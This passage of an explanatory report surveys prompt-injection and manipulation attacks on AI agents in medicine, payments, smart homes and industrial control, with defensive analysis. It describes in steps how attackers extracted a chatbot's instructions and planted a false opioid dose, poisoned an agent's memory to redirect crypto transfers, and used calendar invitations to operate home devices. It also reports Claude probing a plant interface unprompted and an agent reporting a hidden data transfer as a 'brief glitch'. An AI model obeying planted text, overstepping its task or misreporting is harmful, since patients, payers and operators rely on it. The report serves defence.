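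Naik and colleagues tested five models with 3,000 runs each. A run counted as a success only if the right numbers reached the right address. The table gives the average number of user questions per successful leak, with a range for the three database sizes. In half the runs, the attacker knew how the private table was organised.

| Model used for all the agents | Attacker knows the table's layout | Attacker does not know it |
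|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | One leak in 1,500 runs | No leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | No leaks |

Keeping the layout secret helped only a little, and the size of the database made no consistent difference. Claude Sonnet 4 often identified the planted text as suspicious. However, it leaked private data when Naik and colleagues removed the notification agent and had the attacker ask for that data to be copied into the public table. This worked about once in 78 questions on the smallest database and once in 450–500 on the larger ones.

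With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini as the agents under it, the system leaked about once in every 6–16 questions, nearly as often as with GPT-4.1 mini alone. The database agent had reworded the attacker's instructions, so the text that reached the orchestrator was no longer obviously hostile. With the two models swapped, the system leaked at most once in 84 questions. A company that can afford only one resistant model should probably use it for the agent that reads outside text, not for the orchestrator.

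Naik and colleagues tested only five models, all from 2025, used databases with at most 100 rows per table, and tried no defences beyond the access controls. They left open how the attacker would get text into the public table, though they suggest that a junior employee or a customer filing a complaint might manage it. They calculate that a leak rate of 1 in 500 could expose a 100-person company's data within five days. This seems to assume that everyone asks one question a day and has access to the private table, and few companies would give everyone that access. But the planted text stays in the database until someone removes it, so a leak could still happen weeks later.

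### What authenticated messages leave open

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents prove their identity to one another and sign their commands cryptographically. Each message should also let the recipient check that it is unaltered and recent, so that an attacker can't record a genuine payment order and resend it. These measures work well against an outsider who impersonates an agent or tampers with its messages. Bankrbot could have ignored Grok's reply if it had accepted only orders signed by the wallet's owner.

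Signatures would not have stopped OMNI-LEAK, because every message in that attack came from the agent that appeared to send it. A signature identifies the sender, but not whose instructions the sender is following. The receiving agent would also need source labels like those used in information-flow control. Without them, it should treat another agent's report as cautiously as it would a web page.

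Naik and colleagues recommend a monitor at every exchange between agents, but they didn't test one. Their mixed-model result suggests that a monitor looking for hostile wording would work best where the database agent reads the table, before any agent has reworded the attack. A check for Social Security numbers in outgoing email would not depend on how the instructions are worded. An attacker could try to evade that check by having the agent encode the numbers, so the notification agent should also be able to email only addresses the company has approved.

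## How a manipulated agent affects medical treatment and payments

A false statement in an agent's output causes harm only when a person or program acts on it. When the poisoned health-record agent returned the wrong patient's data, for example, a doctor would still have had to treat someone based on that data for it to cause harm. The harm a manipulated agent can do therefore depends largely on what checks its output before a pharmacy or bank acts on it, and on whether anyone can reverse the action.

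### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic is a New York company that runs a public medical chatbot and offers video appointments with its own doctors. In January 2026, Utah began letting the company use AI to renew prescriptions, which the law normally reserves for licensed professionals. The state did this through a regulatory sandbox, which temporarily waives certain rules so companies can test new technology.

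Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes how an AI system handles prescription renewals. A patient confirms that she lives in Utah, picks a medicine from a list of about 190, answers a few questions and pays $4. If the AI approves the request, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days.

The pilot has three phases. Doctronic's doctors first review 250 requests in each group of medicines before any renewal reaches a pharmacy. They review the next 1,000 after the renewals have reached the pharmacy. Then the AI works without routine review, although doctors still handle the cases it escalates and check a random sample of the rest. Doctors can stop a bad renewal before the pharmacy receives it only in the first phase. The second phase may also be weaker than designed, since Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*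 reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in it.

### The false dosing bulletin

Mindgard, a London company that sells tools for finding weaknesses in AI systems, tested Doctronic's public chatbot on 9 January, a few days after the pilot began. Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* describes a direct prompt injection, in which the patient is the attacker.

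1. The researchers got the chatbot to reveal about 60 pages of its standing instructions. These included the date when its training knowledge ended, in June 2024.
2. They offered to bring it up to date and pasted in a bulletin from a medical regulator that does not exist. The bulletin tripled the standard starting dose of OxyContin, an opioid painkiller. The chatbot accepted it.
3. They posed as a patient with chronic back pain who wanted only the standard dose.
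4. They asked to see a human doctor. The chatbot then wrote a summary of the case, which Doctronic sends to the doctor before the video call. The tripled dose appeared in the summary as the recommended treatment.
5. They started a new chat. Doctronic had saved the summary as the patient's medical history and added it to the chatbot's standing instructions, so the false dose was still there and nobody had to repeat the attack.

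A doctor would probably be suspicious of a patient who demanded three times the normal dose of an opioid. But in the summary, the dose looked like the AI's own advice. Mindgard adds that doctors are available within 10–15 minutes of a booking, which leaves little time to study the summary. It also notes that Doctronic advertises 99.2% agreement between its treatment plans and those of doctors, a figure that gives doctors who believe it less reason to check.

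An attacker could also delete the original chat and leave only the saved summary, which looked like an ordinary medical history. Unlike a poisoned memory that many users share, the false dose affected only later chats on that patient's account, but someone else in the household who used the account could still have received bad advice.

Mindgard's test involved no prescription requests or real consultations, so nobody knows whether a doctor would have accepted the dose. The test does show that a patient could put false guidance into a document that a doctor was supposed to rely on.

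Mindgard reported the problem to Doctronic on 23 January and sent the details the same day. Doctronic closed the support request two days later, then closed it again after Mindgard objected that nothing had changed. Mindgard published its findings in March, when its researchers told Axios that the flaws were still there.

### What the Utah system checks

Doctronic's main reply was that Mindgard had tested the wrong system. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* confirms that the researchers used the public chatbot, not the version that handles renewals in Utah. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's two chief executives, set out the differences in MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot*:

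- The Utah AI can renew only medicines that a clinician has already prescribed, and it takes these from the patient's records, not from the conversation.
- It can renew only drugs on the fixed list, which contains no controlled substances such as OxyContin.
- It cannot start a treatment or change a dose.
- Separate software checks doses and drug interactions against outside clinical databases.
- Unusual behaviour sends the case to a human doctor.

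Doctronic also uses a second AI to monitor conversations for signs of danger, but an attacker may be able to manipulate that model too. The fixed list is a stronger protection because ordinary program code enforces it, and showing the system a bulletin doesn't change that code. Pavelle argued that a researcher can get the chatbot to say it will prescribe a forbidden drug, but that this doesn't issue a prescription.

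If this description is right, Mindgard's attack would have failed in Utah at several points, because the drug is not on the list, the patient had no earlier prescription for it, and the AI cannot raise a dose. But the description comes from Doctronic, and Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told MedCity News that his organisation could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version of the chatbot existed. The state did its own review and reached a conclusion close to Doctronic's. The *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public page on the pilot, concludes that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm "to typical users". An attacker is not a typical user, but the page also mentions hard stops that keep the system from dispensing controlled substances to anyone.

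The fixed checks can confirm that a patient has a prescription for a drug at a given dose, but not that the drug is still right for that patient. To judge that, the AI relies partly on the patient's answers, which may be false or incomplete.

The AI also has less to compare those answers with than Pavelle's phrase "medical records" might suggest. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) says the AI works from Surescripts, a record of what pharmacies have dispensed. Surescripts does not reliably show blood tests, blood pressure, new diagnoses or a hospital doctor's decision to stop a drug. For example, a hospital might take a patient off a blood thinner after a bleed, and the patient might request a renewal the following week without mentioning it. An outside database of safe doses would not catch the mistake, because the drug is on the list, the dose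 matches, and the old prescription may still look active.

The state argued that it had already excluded the drugs for which this matters most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. Its own memorandum weakens that argument. In it, the state proposes requiring recent laboratory results for two blood thinners, an antiplatelet drug and a diuretic, all on the list, and removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list.

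### The medical board and the data

Before then, on 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) had asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after the launch and argued that every renewal needs a fresh clinical judgement about side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works.

The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was safe because a licensed doctor still reviewed every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. That answer was reasonable in April, but the plan is to remove that review later in the pilot. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that doctors were still reviewing every refill in July and the company expected to move to full automation soon.

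In May, the state published results for the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors wanted more information in 9% of the cases where the AI recommended renewal, or about 6.5% of all cases. The table shows all the results as shares of all cases.

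| AI's decision | Reviewing doctor's view | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 65.5% |
| Renew | Wanted more information, such as a laboratory result | 6.5% |
| Escalate | Agreed | 19.3% |
| Escalate | Thought the AI was too cautious | 8.7% |

Doctronic prefers a higher figure, 97% agreement. Fierce Healthcare reports that a second doctor reviewed the renewals the first had questioned, and that in 97% of cases at least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate. This method can only raise the score, because no second doctor reviewed the cases where the first agreed with the AI. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so if that information was incomplete, they would tend to miss the same problems as the AI.

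Even a perfect version of this study would be weak evidence of how well the system resists attacks. It measured how often the AI made a sensible decision about the patients who used it, nearly all of whom presumably wanted the right medicine and answered honestly. An attacker chooses the input most likely to make the system fail. If one recommendation in 1,000 came from a successful attack, and the reviewing doctors rejected them all, the agreement rate would fall by only 0.1 percentage points. A system could therefore agree with doctors 97% of the time and still do whatever a skilled attacker wanted. Measuring the Utah system's resistance would require a test like Mindgard's on the system itself, with its pharmacy records and fixed checks in place.

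Later figures also suggest that the AI is less accurate in ordinary use than earlier figures indicated. Nonalgorithmic summarises data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published on 22 October. Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Doctors flagged 13 of the reviewed renewals for safety concerns, and in each case both reviewers disagreed with the AI. If all 13 were among the completed renewals, they made up at least 2% of that group.

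The AI recommended renewal 72% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with fewer than 600 completed renewals. Many patients may have given up or asked for ineligible drugs before the AI reached a decision, in which case the 72% would exclude their requests. The state has recruited ten volunteer clinicians to review the company's data, and their independent review may settle this.

### Utah's October expansion

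On 5 October, Utah announced three more medical pilots, run by other companies. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes one by August AI that closely resembles Doctronic's. It will use Surescripts data to renew existing prescriptions for adults in stable health, but it cannot start a drug or change a dose. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that this pilot will begin with about 148 lower-risk medicines, and that the state has asked for better links to patients' records and an outside evaluation. In another pilot, Expect Fitness will use AI to draft exercise plans for pelvic-floor conditions.

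Nolla Health's pilot goes further, because its AI writes first prescriptions for acne. Doctronic can compare the AI's choice with an earlier prescription, but Nolla cannot. Safety therefore depends more on the list of drugs, which contains only eight creams and gels. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), a doctor will approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and review those for the next 400 weekly. After that, a doctor will check at least 10% once a month. A bad prescription could go unnoticed for a month, but an unsuitable acne cream will usually cause dryness or peeling, so this schedule is much easier to justify for acne creams than for a blood thinner.

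The state has also made it somewhat easier to hold Doctronic responsible for mistakes. The company's terms of service had disclaimed malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated presentation to the medical board, lists changes to the terms among the improvements to the pilot. A company that has to pay for its AI's mistakes has more reason to look for them.

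### Medical advice with no pharmacy in between

A general chatbot has none of Utah's fixed checks, so a patient who asks it for advice may buy what it recommends or stop taking a prescribed drug. Lee, Jun and colleagues tested this situation in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (JAMA Network Open, December 2025).

The researchers wrote 12 scenarios, ranging in potential harm from unnecessary supplements to opioids and drugs that cause birth defects. They ran 216 simulated conversations. In half of them, a program attacked the model by adding hidden text to the patient's messages, as malicious software in a web browser might. For the most dangerous scenarios, the added text included made-up medical evidence. An attack counted as successful if the model gave the harmful recommendation at the fourth turn, when the patient had to decide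 what to do.

The attacks succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%). In the most dangerous scenarios, which included recommending thalidomide during pregnancy, they succeeded in 33 of 36 (91.7%). The harmful advice persisted in later turns in 69.4% of the attacked conversations. The attacks succeeded in every conversation with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and in 30 of 36 with Claude 3 Haiku.

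All three were small, cheap models, and their developers have since replaced them. Lee and colleagues also tested one pregnancy scenario on three of the best models of late 2025. The attack succeeded in all five trials against GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Five trials per model are too few to give a reliable success rate.

Those models are out of date too. Newer models from Anthropic and Google resist prompt injection much better in tests of office work, coding and web browsing, so a repeat of the study would probably find lower rates. The size of the drop is less certain, because invented evidence about a drug, like the supplier's false coating charge, contains no obvious command of the kind models are trained to ignore.

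### How an agent's payment is authorised

Payments have long had the kind of fixed check that Doctronic describes. Before a bank moves money, it checks who is asking (authentication) and whether that person may make this payment (authorisation). Its software compares the amount with the balance and any limits, and may hold a payment to an unfamiliar recipient. European Union rules require the customer's confirmation of most online payments to apply to one amount and one recipient, so a thief who changes either invalidates the confirmation.

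An agent can weaken these checks because it may supply both the request and the proof of identity. How much it weakens them depends on what access the customer has given it. An agent with the customer's password can generally do anything the customer can, but one with a card number limited to £200 at a single shop can lose at most £200. The customer can also approve each payment, which offers good protection as long as the approval screen shows the true amount and recipient and the customer reads it.

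Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, is meant to prove to shops and banks what a customer authorised. It uses mandates, which are digital records that the customer signs cryptographically. For example, a clinic manager who asks an agent to reorder examination gloves would sign a mandate for that purchase.

1. If the manager will be away, she signs an intent mandate in advance. It sets out what the agent may buy and on what conditions, such as nitrile gloves for no more than £300.
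2. If she is present, the agent finds the gloves and fills a basket. She checks it and signs a cart mandate, which fixes the exact items and the price.
3. A payment mandate tells the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present.

A hijacked agent cannot change a signed basket without invalidating the signature, and in a dispute, the bank can see what the manager agreed to. But the agent still chooses what goes into the basket.

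*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested that weak point. The researchers built a working shopping agent on the protocol, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and then attacked it. Text they planted in a product's details made the agent rank that product above its competitors, and prompts they injected got the agent to reveal a user's sensitive data. Simple prompts worked reliably, and neither attack required forging a signature.

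The researchers tested only one agent, which they had built themselves on a model that Google has since replaced, so the test doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed in real shops. It does show that a manipulated agent can still obtain a valid signature. The manager may sign for overpriced gloves because the agent put them at the top of the list, and the record will correctly show that she approved them. She can at least see the price if she is present, but if she is away, her protection depends on how precisely she wrote the intent mandate. A mandate for one product code from two named suppliers leaves an attacker little to manipulate, whereas a mandate for "the best gloves under £300" could let a supplier manipulate the agent into buying bad gloves at £299.

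### False memories in cryptocurrency agents

Cryptocurrency agents often have fewer checks than this. ElizaOS is free software for building agents that post on social media and trade cryptocurrency. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan and colleagues (2025) planted a false record in its memory, the kind of poisoning described in the previous section.

The attacker sent the agent a message on the chat service Discord, worded to look like an administrator's instruction to send all transfers to a particular address. The agent saved the message in a memory shared across all its users and connected services. When a different person, who had never seen the Discord message, later asked for a transfer on X, the agent retrieved the false instruction and sent the money to the attacker's address.

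The wallet software followed its own rules when it signed the agent's properly formed order. If it had checked the recipient against the user's request, or accepted only addresses the owner had already approved, the transfer would have failed whatever the memory contained.

Patlan and colleagues then built a benchmark with more than 150 cryptocurrency tasks and more than 500 attacks. Warnings in the prompt gave little protection once the attacker had corrupted the stored text. Extra training worked considerably better and did not make the agent noticeably worse at simple, single-step tasks. However, the tests used models from early 2025 or before, and the attackers did not adapt to the training, unlike those who later beat Meta SecAlign.

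### Payments that nobody can reverse

Whether money lost through a hijacked agent can be recovered depends on how the agent pays. A credit card customer can dispute a charge, and US law limits the customer's liability for unauthorised use to $50. A bank can sometimes recall a transfer if the recipient hasn't yet moved the money. With most cryptocurrencies, no bank or operator can reverse a completed transfer, so the owner has to rely on the recipient to return it. Most of the money taken from Grok's wallet was returned, but there was no way to force its return through the payment system.

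The legal protection for bank payments also has gaps that matter for agents. US rules limit a consumer's losses from unauthorised electronic transfers, usually to $50 if the customer reports a stolen card or password within two business days. However, if a customer gives someone access to their account, that person's transfers generally count as authorised until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them. A bank could argue that this applies to a customer who gave an agent the password, even if an attacker then hijacked the agent. The customer could reply that nobody authorised the attacker. The rules long predate AI agents and don't clearly settle the question.

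Businesses have less protection than consumers, because the US consumer rules do not cover accounts like a hospital's. If the hospital's agent sends a payment with valid credentials, the hospital will often bear the loss, as long as its bank followed a reasonable security procedure that both had agreed on. Fast payment systems make recovery harder, because the money arrives within seconds and a thief can move it again just as quickly.

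An organisation can create some of this protection itself by delaying payments it could not recover. If a hospital's agent can prepare a transfer to a new supplier but the bank holds it until the next day, staff have a chance to notice a changed account number. The delay matters little for an invoice due in 30 days. A trader who needs to buy within seconds will not accept it, so a low spending limit is more practical for a trading agent. In medicine, a pharmacist can still query a prescription between its renewal and the first dose, and in the later phases of Utah's pilot that pharmacist may be the first person to look at it.

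## How a manipulated agent can affect power, water and industrial equipment

No public report describes a hijacked AI agent disrupting a real power station, waterworks or factory. The nearest evidence comes from a demonstration on home devices, measurements on a small network of agents, and simulations of a nuclear control room and a power grid. Plants tend to have more safeguards than a pharmacy or a bank, because engineers design them to stay safe when a controller or an operator fails. An attack usually has to get past several safeguards to damage anything, though some plants lack ones they should have.

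### Three routes to a machine

Suppose the water company from the earlier examples also has a maintenance agent. It runs on the office network, reads manufacturers' service bulletins and exported sensor readings, answers operators' questions and drafts work orders. An attacker plants text in a bulletin, hoping to make a storage tank overflow.

The simplest way for a manipulated agent to cause harm is to give an operator bad advice, such as saying that a tank's high-level alarm is a known sensor fault and that the pumps can keep running. This fails if the operator looks at a second gauge or sends someone to the tank. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. It also warns that people who rely heavily on AI may lose manual skills and miss whatever the AI misses. The operator's checks may therefore get weaker the longer the agent gives good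 advice.

The attacker could instead have the agent add an instruction to a work order, among 20 routine items, to move the alarm from 90% full to 99%. An engineer approves the list, and a technician types the new value into the controller. Separating the office network from the plant network doesn't prevent this, because the technician carries the change across. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) argues that industry is especially exposed to such attacks because many industrial AI tools read existing documents to write new ones, which then shape later technical work. The paper reports no earlier research on these attacks, so the evidence on this route is limited.

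An agent with direct control can start pumps or change settings through a tool, so an attacker may not need to fool a person. The table lists the main barriers on each route.

| Route | What the hijacked agent does | Main barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Misleads the operator | Operator's own checks; limits in the controller; independent safety system |
| Changed order or setting | Puts a wrong value in a document | Engineer's approval; comparison with approved settings; test after the work; independent safety system |
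| Direct control | Sends a command to equipment | Network separation; authentication of commands; human approval; limits in the controller; independent safety system |

An independent safety system has its own sensor and its own way of making the process safe. For example, a float switch can cut power to the pumps when the tank is full, whatever the agent, operator or controller does. But if a work order can take the float switch out of service for repair, an attacker who controls the order may be able to disable the switch first.

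### Attacks on real plants

Network separation, one of these barriers, is often missing in practice, and attackers have reached plant equipment without using an AI agent. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* reports a 2026 warning from US agencies about attacks on Siemens controllers, which the attackers found by scanning the internet. In July, another attack hit the operational technology of 30 community water systems in Minnesota.

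Manual operation has a better record. *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, a newsletter article by Hammer based largely on government documents, describes a 2023 attack on a water pumping station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The station's controller was connected to the internet and still had its factory password. The operators took the controller offline and ran the station by hand. In 2020, malicious software spread from a gas company's office network to its control network and locked the operators' screens. It did not affect the controllers, and the company kept control of its equipment.

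AI played a large part in an attack on a water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico, between December 2025 and February 2026. *AI in the Breach*, a report by the industrial security company Dragos, analysed more than 350 files from the intrusion, mostly AI-written scripts. The attacker used Claude to plan and carry out much of the work and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse data. SecurityWeek reports that Claude found a management interface for plant systems on an internal server without being asked to look for one. It then recommended guessing the password.

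The attempt to enter the plant systems failed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*. The attacker used AI as a tool rather than hijacking an agent, but the incident suggests that attackers no longer need much industrial experience to recognise a route from the office network to the plant. A utility's own agent could make finding that route even easier if it already had the network diagrams.

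### Calendar invitations that operated home devices

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) provide the best evidence that a stranger's text can make a widely used agent operate a physical device. For *Invitation Is All You Need!*, they attacked Google's Gemini assistant, which could read a user's calendar and control smart-home devices.

1. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. This requires only the victim's email address, plus calendar settings that accept the invitation.
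2. The victim asks Gemini about upcoming events. A calendar agent fetches the titles and passes them to the main agent.
3. The instructions tell the main agent to wait until the victim types something ordinary, such as thanks.
4. The victim thanks Gemini, and the main agent has Google Home open a window.

Google had tried to prevent this kind of attack by keeping each agent's context separate and letting only the main agent start the others. But the main agent still had to read the calendar agent's output, which contained the planted instructions. The same method turned on a boiler and the lights.

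Nassi and colleagues ran the attacks on their own accounts and recorded them on video. The recordings prove that the attacks can work, but not how often. Google learned of the attacks in February 2025 and added user confirmation for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better detection of injected text. In its statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", which is hard to reconcile with videos of a live product opening a window. Nassi and colleagues estimated that the defences they recommended would reduce every risk to medium or lower, but they based this on rescoring the risks, not on repeating the attacks.

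A home has few of the safeguards that a waterworks has. No operator reviewed the command to open the window, and no independent system was there to keep it shut. An office building or clinic that connects an assistant to its heating and doors may be protected more like a home than a waterworks.

### Forged commands and lost connections

An attacker who can send messages on a plant's network may not need to hijack the agent. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, using three agents that controlled lights, switches and other household devices. The agents ran on a desktop computer, a phone and a mini-PC, and communicated through MQTT, a common messaging standard for connected devices.

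The researchers sent four kinds of forged message: a command with no sender, a command with a false sender, an old command sent again, and a message sent directly to a safety channel. The system accepted all four. Sending a command and confirming that a light had changed took 117 milliseconds on average. A person could not step in that fast, but a monitoring program might stop slower equipment, such as a motorised valve that takes a second or two to move.

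The forgeries also had an unplanned effect on one agent, which began to treat all messages as suspicious and refused genuine commands until a person confirmed them through a separate chat service. An attacker could therefore disable an agent by sending obvious forgeries. Signed messages, which engineers already use in industrial control, would address both problems, but Zhan and colleagues did not test any fixes.

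They also tested a failure by switching off the phone's Wi-Fi. Its agent was unreachable for 35.7 seconds, and nobody could have monitored its actions in that time. The backup connection was a USB link meant for software developers, so the gap would probably be shorter in most real systems.

In another test, the researchers sent the phone's agent 109 kilobytes of sensor data, more than its local model could process. The software passed the data to a cloud AI service without notifying anyone, and the agent reported only a "brief glitch". The researchers discovered the transfer by inspecting network traffic. An attacker could cause the same leak by overloading the agent. However, the paper also lists a cloud model as the one the phone's agent normally used, which makes the result less clear.

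These results come from one home network, and Zhan and colleagues left out prompt injection. The results matter for plants mainly because an agent inherits the weaknesses of the messaging system its equipment uses. If a controller obeys any correctly formatted message, a language model that is harder to manipulate will not protect it.

### A simulated nuclear control room

Experiments on agents in charge of a plant have so far used simulators. In *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), five agents played the roles of a nuclear control-room team, including a senior operator and a safety advisor. Attackers sent up to ten messages per session, either by posing as outsiders, managers or suppliers or through a compromised assistant agent. An attack succeeded if the simulator's code determined that the plant had lost any of six critical safety functions.

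The researchers replayed 149 recorded attacks against four small models, and between 8.7% and 12.1% succeeded. They also tested two of the models against new attacks in which the attacker could respond to what the team did.

| Attack sessions in which the plant lost a safety function | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed attacks | 11.4% | 8.7% |
| Fresh attacks, all settings | 23.7% | 37.5% |
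| Fresh attacks, no optional safeguards | 27.1% | 36.4% |
| Fresh attacks, all ten safeguards | 20.2% | 38.5% |

The replayed and fresh attacks covered different sessions, but the gap between their results fits the earlier finding that attackers do much better when they can adapt. The replay figures are therefore probably lower than what a determined attacker would achieve.

The safeguards, which included rate limits and a two-person rule, helped one model but not the other. In one setting with all ten safeguards, adding the safety advisor reduced the attack success rate from 20.8% to 1.4% for GPT-5.4 mini but increased it from 33.3% to 43.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The Haiku advisor approved many requests from people who falsely claimed authority. Each figure comes from only 72 sessions, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the results suggest that a second language model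 is a poor substitute for an independent safety system.

The four models rarely failed on the same replayed attacks. At least one model failed in 50 of the 149 sessions, but no attack succeeded against all four. A plant could therefore require several different models to approve an action, although these attacks were not designed to defeat all four at once.

The simulator represents the plant in text, without realistic reactor physics, and uses simple rules in place of the human who approves major actions. The rates are therefore weak evidence about the danger to a real reactor, but better evidence that a patient attacker can talk a team of small models into unsafe decisions.

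### False readings in a simulated power grid

Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, used more realistic physics to test a more specific decision, whether to lift a limit on solar power exports. Grid operators sometimes set these limits because solar panels raise the voltage on nearby power lines. In the simulation, an agent could ask to lift a limit, and a separate program calculated whether the voltage would stay within 5% of its normal value. The grid had 26 solar installations, and the 1,654 test requests were deliberately close to the voltage limit.

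With accurate data, the program approved only 3% of unsafe requests. When Xia simulated an attacker who knew the operator's model of the grid and could falsify the readings from all the solar installations, it approved 95%. The largest change to any reported voltage was typically about 0.5%, too small to trigger the usual error detection. The agent and the program would agree that an unsafe action was safe because both relied on the same false data.

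Xia's solution was to recalculate the result using readings from four smart meters that the attacker could not alter. After a small trial change to test the grid's response, this check approved 3.1% of unsafe requests. It also rejected 22% of safe ones, compared with 3% for the original program. It would probably reject fewer in everyday use, where most requests are not so close to the limit. Attacks designed against the new check initially got 87% of unsafe requests through, but the rate fell to 20% after Xia fixed the flaw they used.

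The program had to let the independent readings override the suspect data. It approved 8% of unsafe requests when Xia used the four readings as a separate check, but 32% when Xia only added them to the operator's overall estimate of the grid. The rate of false rejections was similar in both cases.

A grid model can also be wrong without an attacker. *TwinGridShield* (2026) checks an agent's commands against a model of the grid before releasing them. Xia notes that its unsafe approvals rose to 30% when the model overstated power line capacity by 20%.

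The simulation also included the current language models Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which did better than Xia had predicted. They consulted the independent meters in 89–100% of runs without being told to verify the data, and none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests with falsified data pushed the voltage over the limit.

Xia then added a note, supposedly from the company that manages the solar installations, saying that no verification was needed. Of 29 unsafe requests per model, Haiku approved two, Sonnet one and Opus none. The independent check blocked all three when Xia applied it outside the agents' control. This is good evidence that current models can notice false readings, but Xia used a fixed note, and a real attacker could keep rewriting it.

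### The December 2025 principles

CISA and its eight partner agencies published their principles after the calendar-invitation study but before the 2026 experiments. The principles are voluntary and address many of the same problems. Four of the recommendations matter most for agents.

CISA's bluntest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. The advice applies even if nobody attacks the agent, because the models can produce plausible but false information. They could still be used to draft reports and suggest maintenance. It can be hard to separate these uses from safety decisions, since advising an operator to ignore an alarm is close to a safety decision even if the operator makes the final choice.

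CISA also prefers systems that push data out of the plant. The plant sends selected readings to a storage area outside its network, where the agent can read them without a lasting connection into the plant. A hijacked agent then has no direct path to the equipment, but it can still give bad advice or write a bad work order. This design also doesn't protect against false readings from the plant itself, like those in Xia's simulation.

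CISA advises limiting the use of AI that controls equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI updates the control logic, CISA suggests that safety thresholds or readings from other sensors trigger human intervention. An operator who sees only the agent's own summary would be in the same position as Xia's first program, so independent readings matter for operators too.

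Finally, plants should be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation, and should decide in advance what level of poor performance triggers the switch. The Aliquippa operators could do this because they still knew how to run the station by hand. If a plant's operators lose those skills, its written fallback plan may not work.

### Why attackers want diagrams and readings

An agent can help an attacker plan physical damage without operating any equipment. Network diagrams show which computers give access to which machines, and documents on safety procedures show what the attacker would have to disable. A long record of pressures, flows and temperatures is also sensitive, even though most individual readings are soon out of date. It can reveal when a plant is busy, how it responds to changes and what normal operation looks like. An attacker could use this to choose a vulnerable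 moment or create false readings that look normal.

Xia's attacker needed this kind of information. Knowing the operator's grid model and measurements let the attacker keep the false readings within the range that error detection would accept.

CISA warns that a model trained on sensor readings may retain them long after they would otherwise have lost their value. It advises against sharing sensitive data with AI models, particularly those hosted by outside companies. Many office agents work in ways that conflict with this advice, but a plant can often share less data. To schedule a repair, the water company's agent may need only a report that a pump is vibrating more than usual, not the pump's full operating history or its place on the network diagram.

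### The case for AI control

Supporters of AI control say it offers faster decisions, more efficient equipment and earlier detection of faults. For language models, the speed advantage is mostly in analysis. An agent can read a thousand pages of logs much faster than an engineer, but conventional controllers already react to routine changes without waiting for a person, and CISA warns that AI may not meet the strict timing requirements of industrial equipment.

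Fault detection does not require control of equipment either. *HydroJEV* (2026) describes a method that takes about a second to distinguish cyber-attacks from faults in a simulated water network. The simulation advances in hourly steps, and the method analyses data ending two to six hours after the problem begins, so an engineer could spend several minutes checking the result before acting with little added delay. CISA's example of predictive maintenance, a fictional generator project that aims to reduce downtime by 25%, also needs only to read data and make recommendations.

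Efficiency is a better argument for active control. A grid with thousands of solar installations may need more small decisions than people can approve one at a time, and each delay can waste electricity. But a language model may not be the best controller. In Xia's simulation, the agents were so cautious that they allowed only 68–76% of the safe extra power in export requests from solar installations. A simple script combined with the independent check allowed 96%, though it let through slightly more of the unsafe requests than the agents did with the same check.

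Active control is easiest to defend when the worst command the agent can send is tolerable. For example, the water company could let an agent schedule pumping for when electricity is cheap, while the controller keeps the water in the tank between fixed levels. The agent would have no access to those level settings or to the float switch. An attacker who hijacked the agent could raise the company's electricity bill, but would need another way in to make the tank overflow.

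## System designs that limit what a hijacked agent can do

The water company's controller would protect its tank no matter what an agent requested. Designers can protect office agents similarly, using ordinary code outside the model to limit which actions the agent can take with which data, even after someone fools the model.

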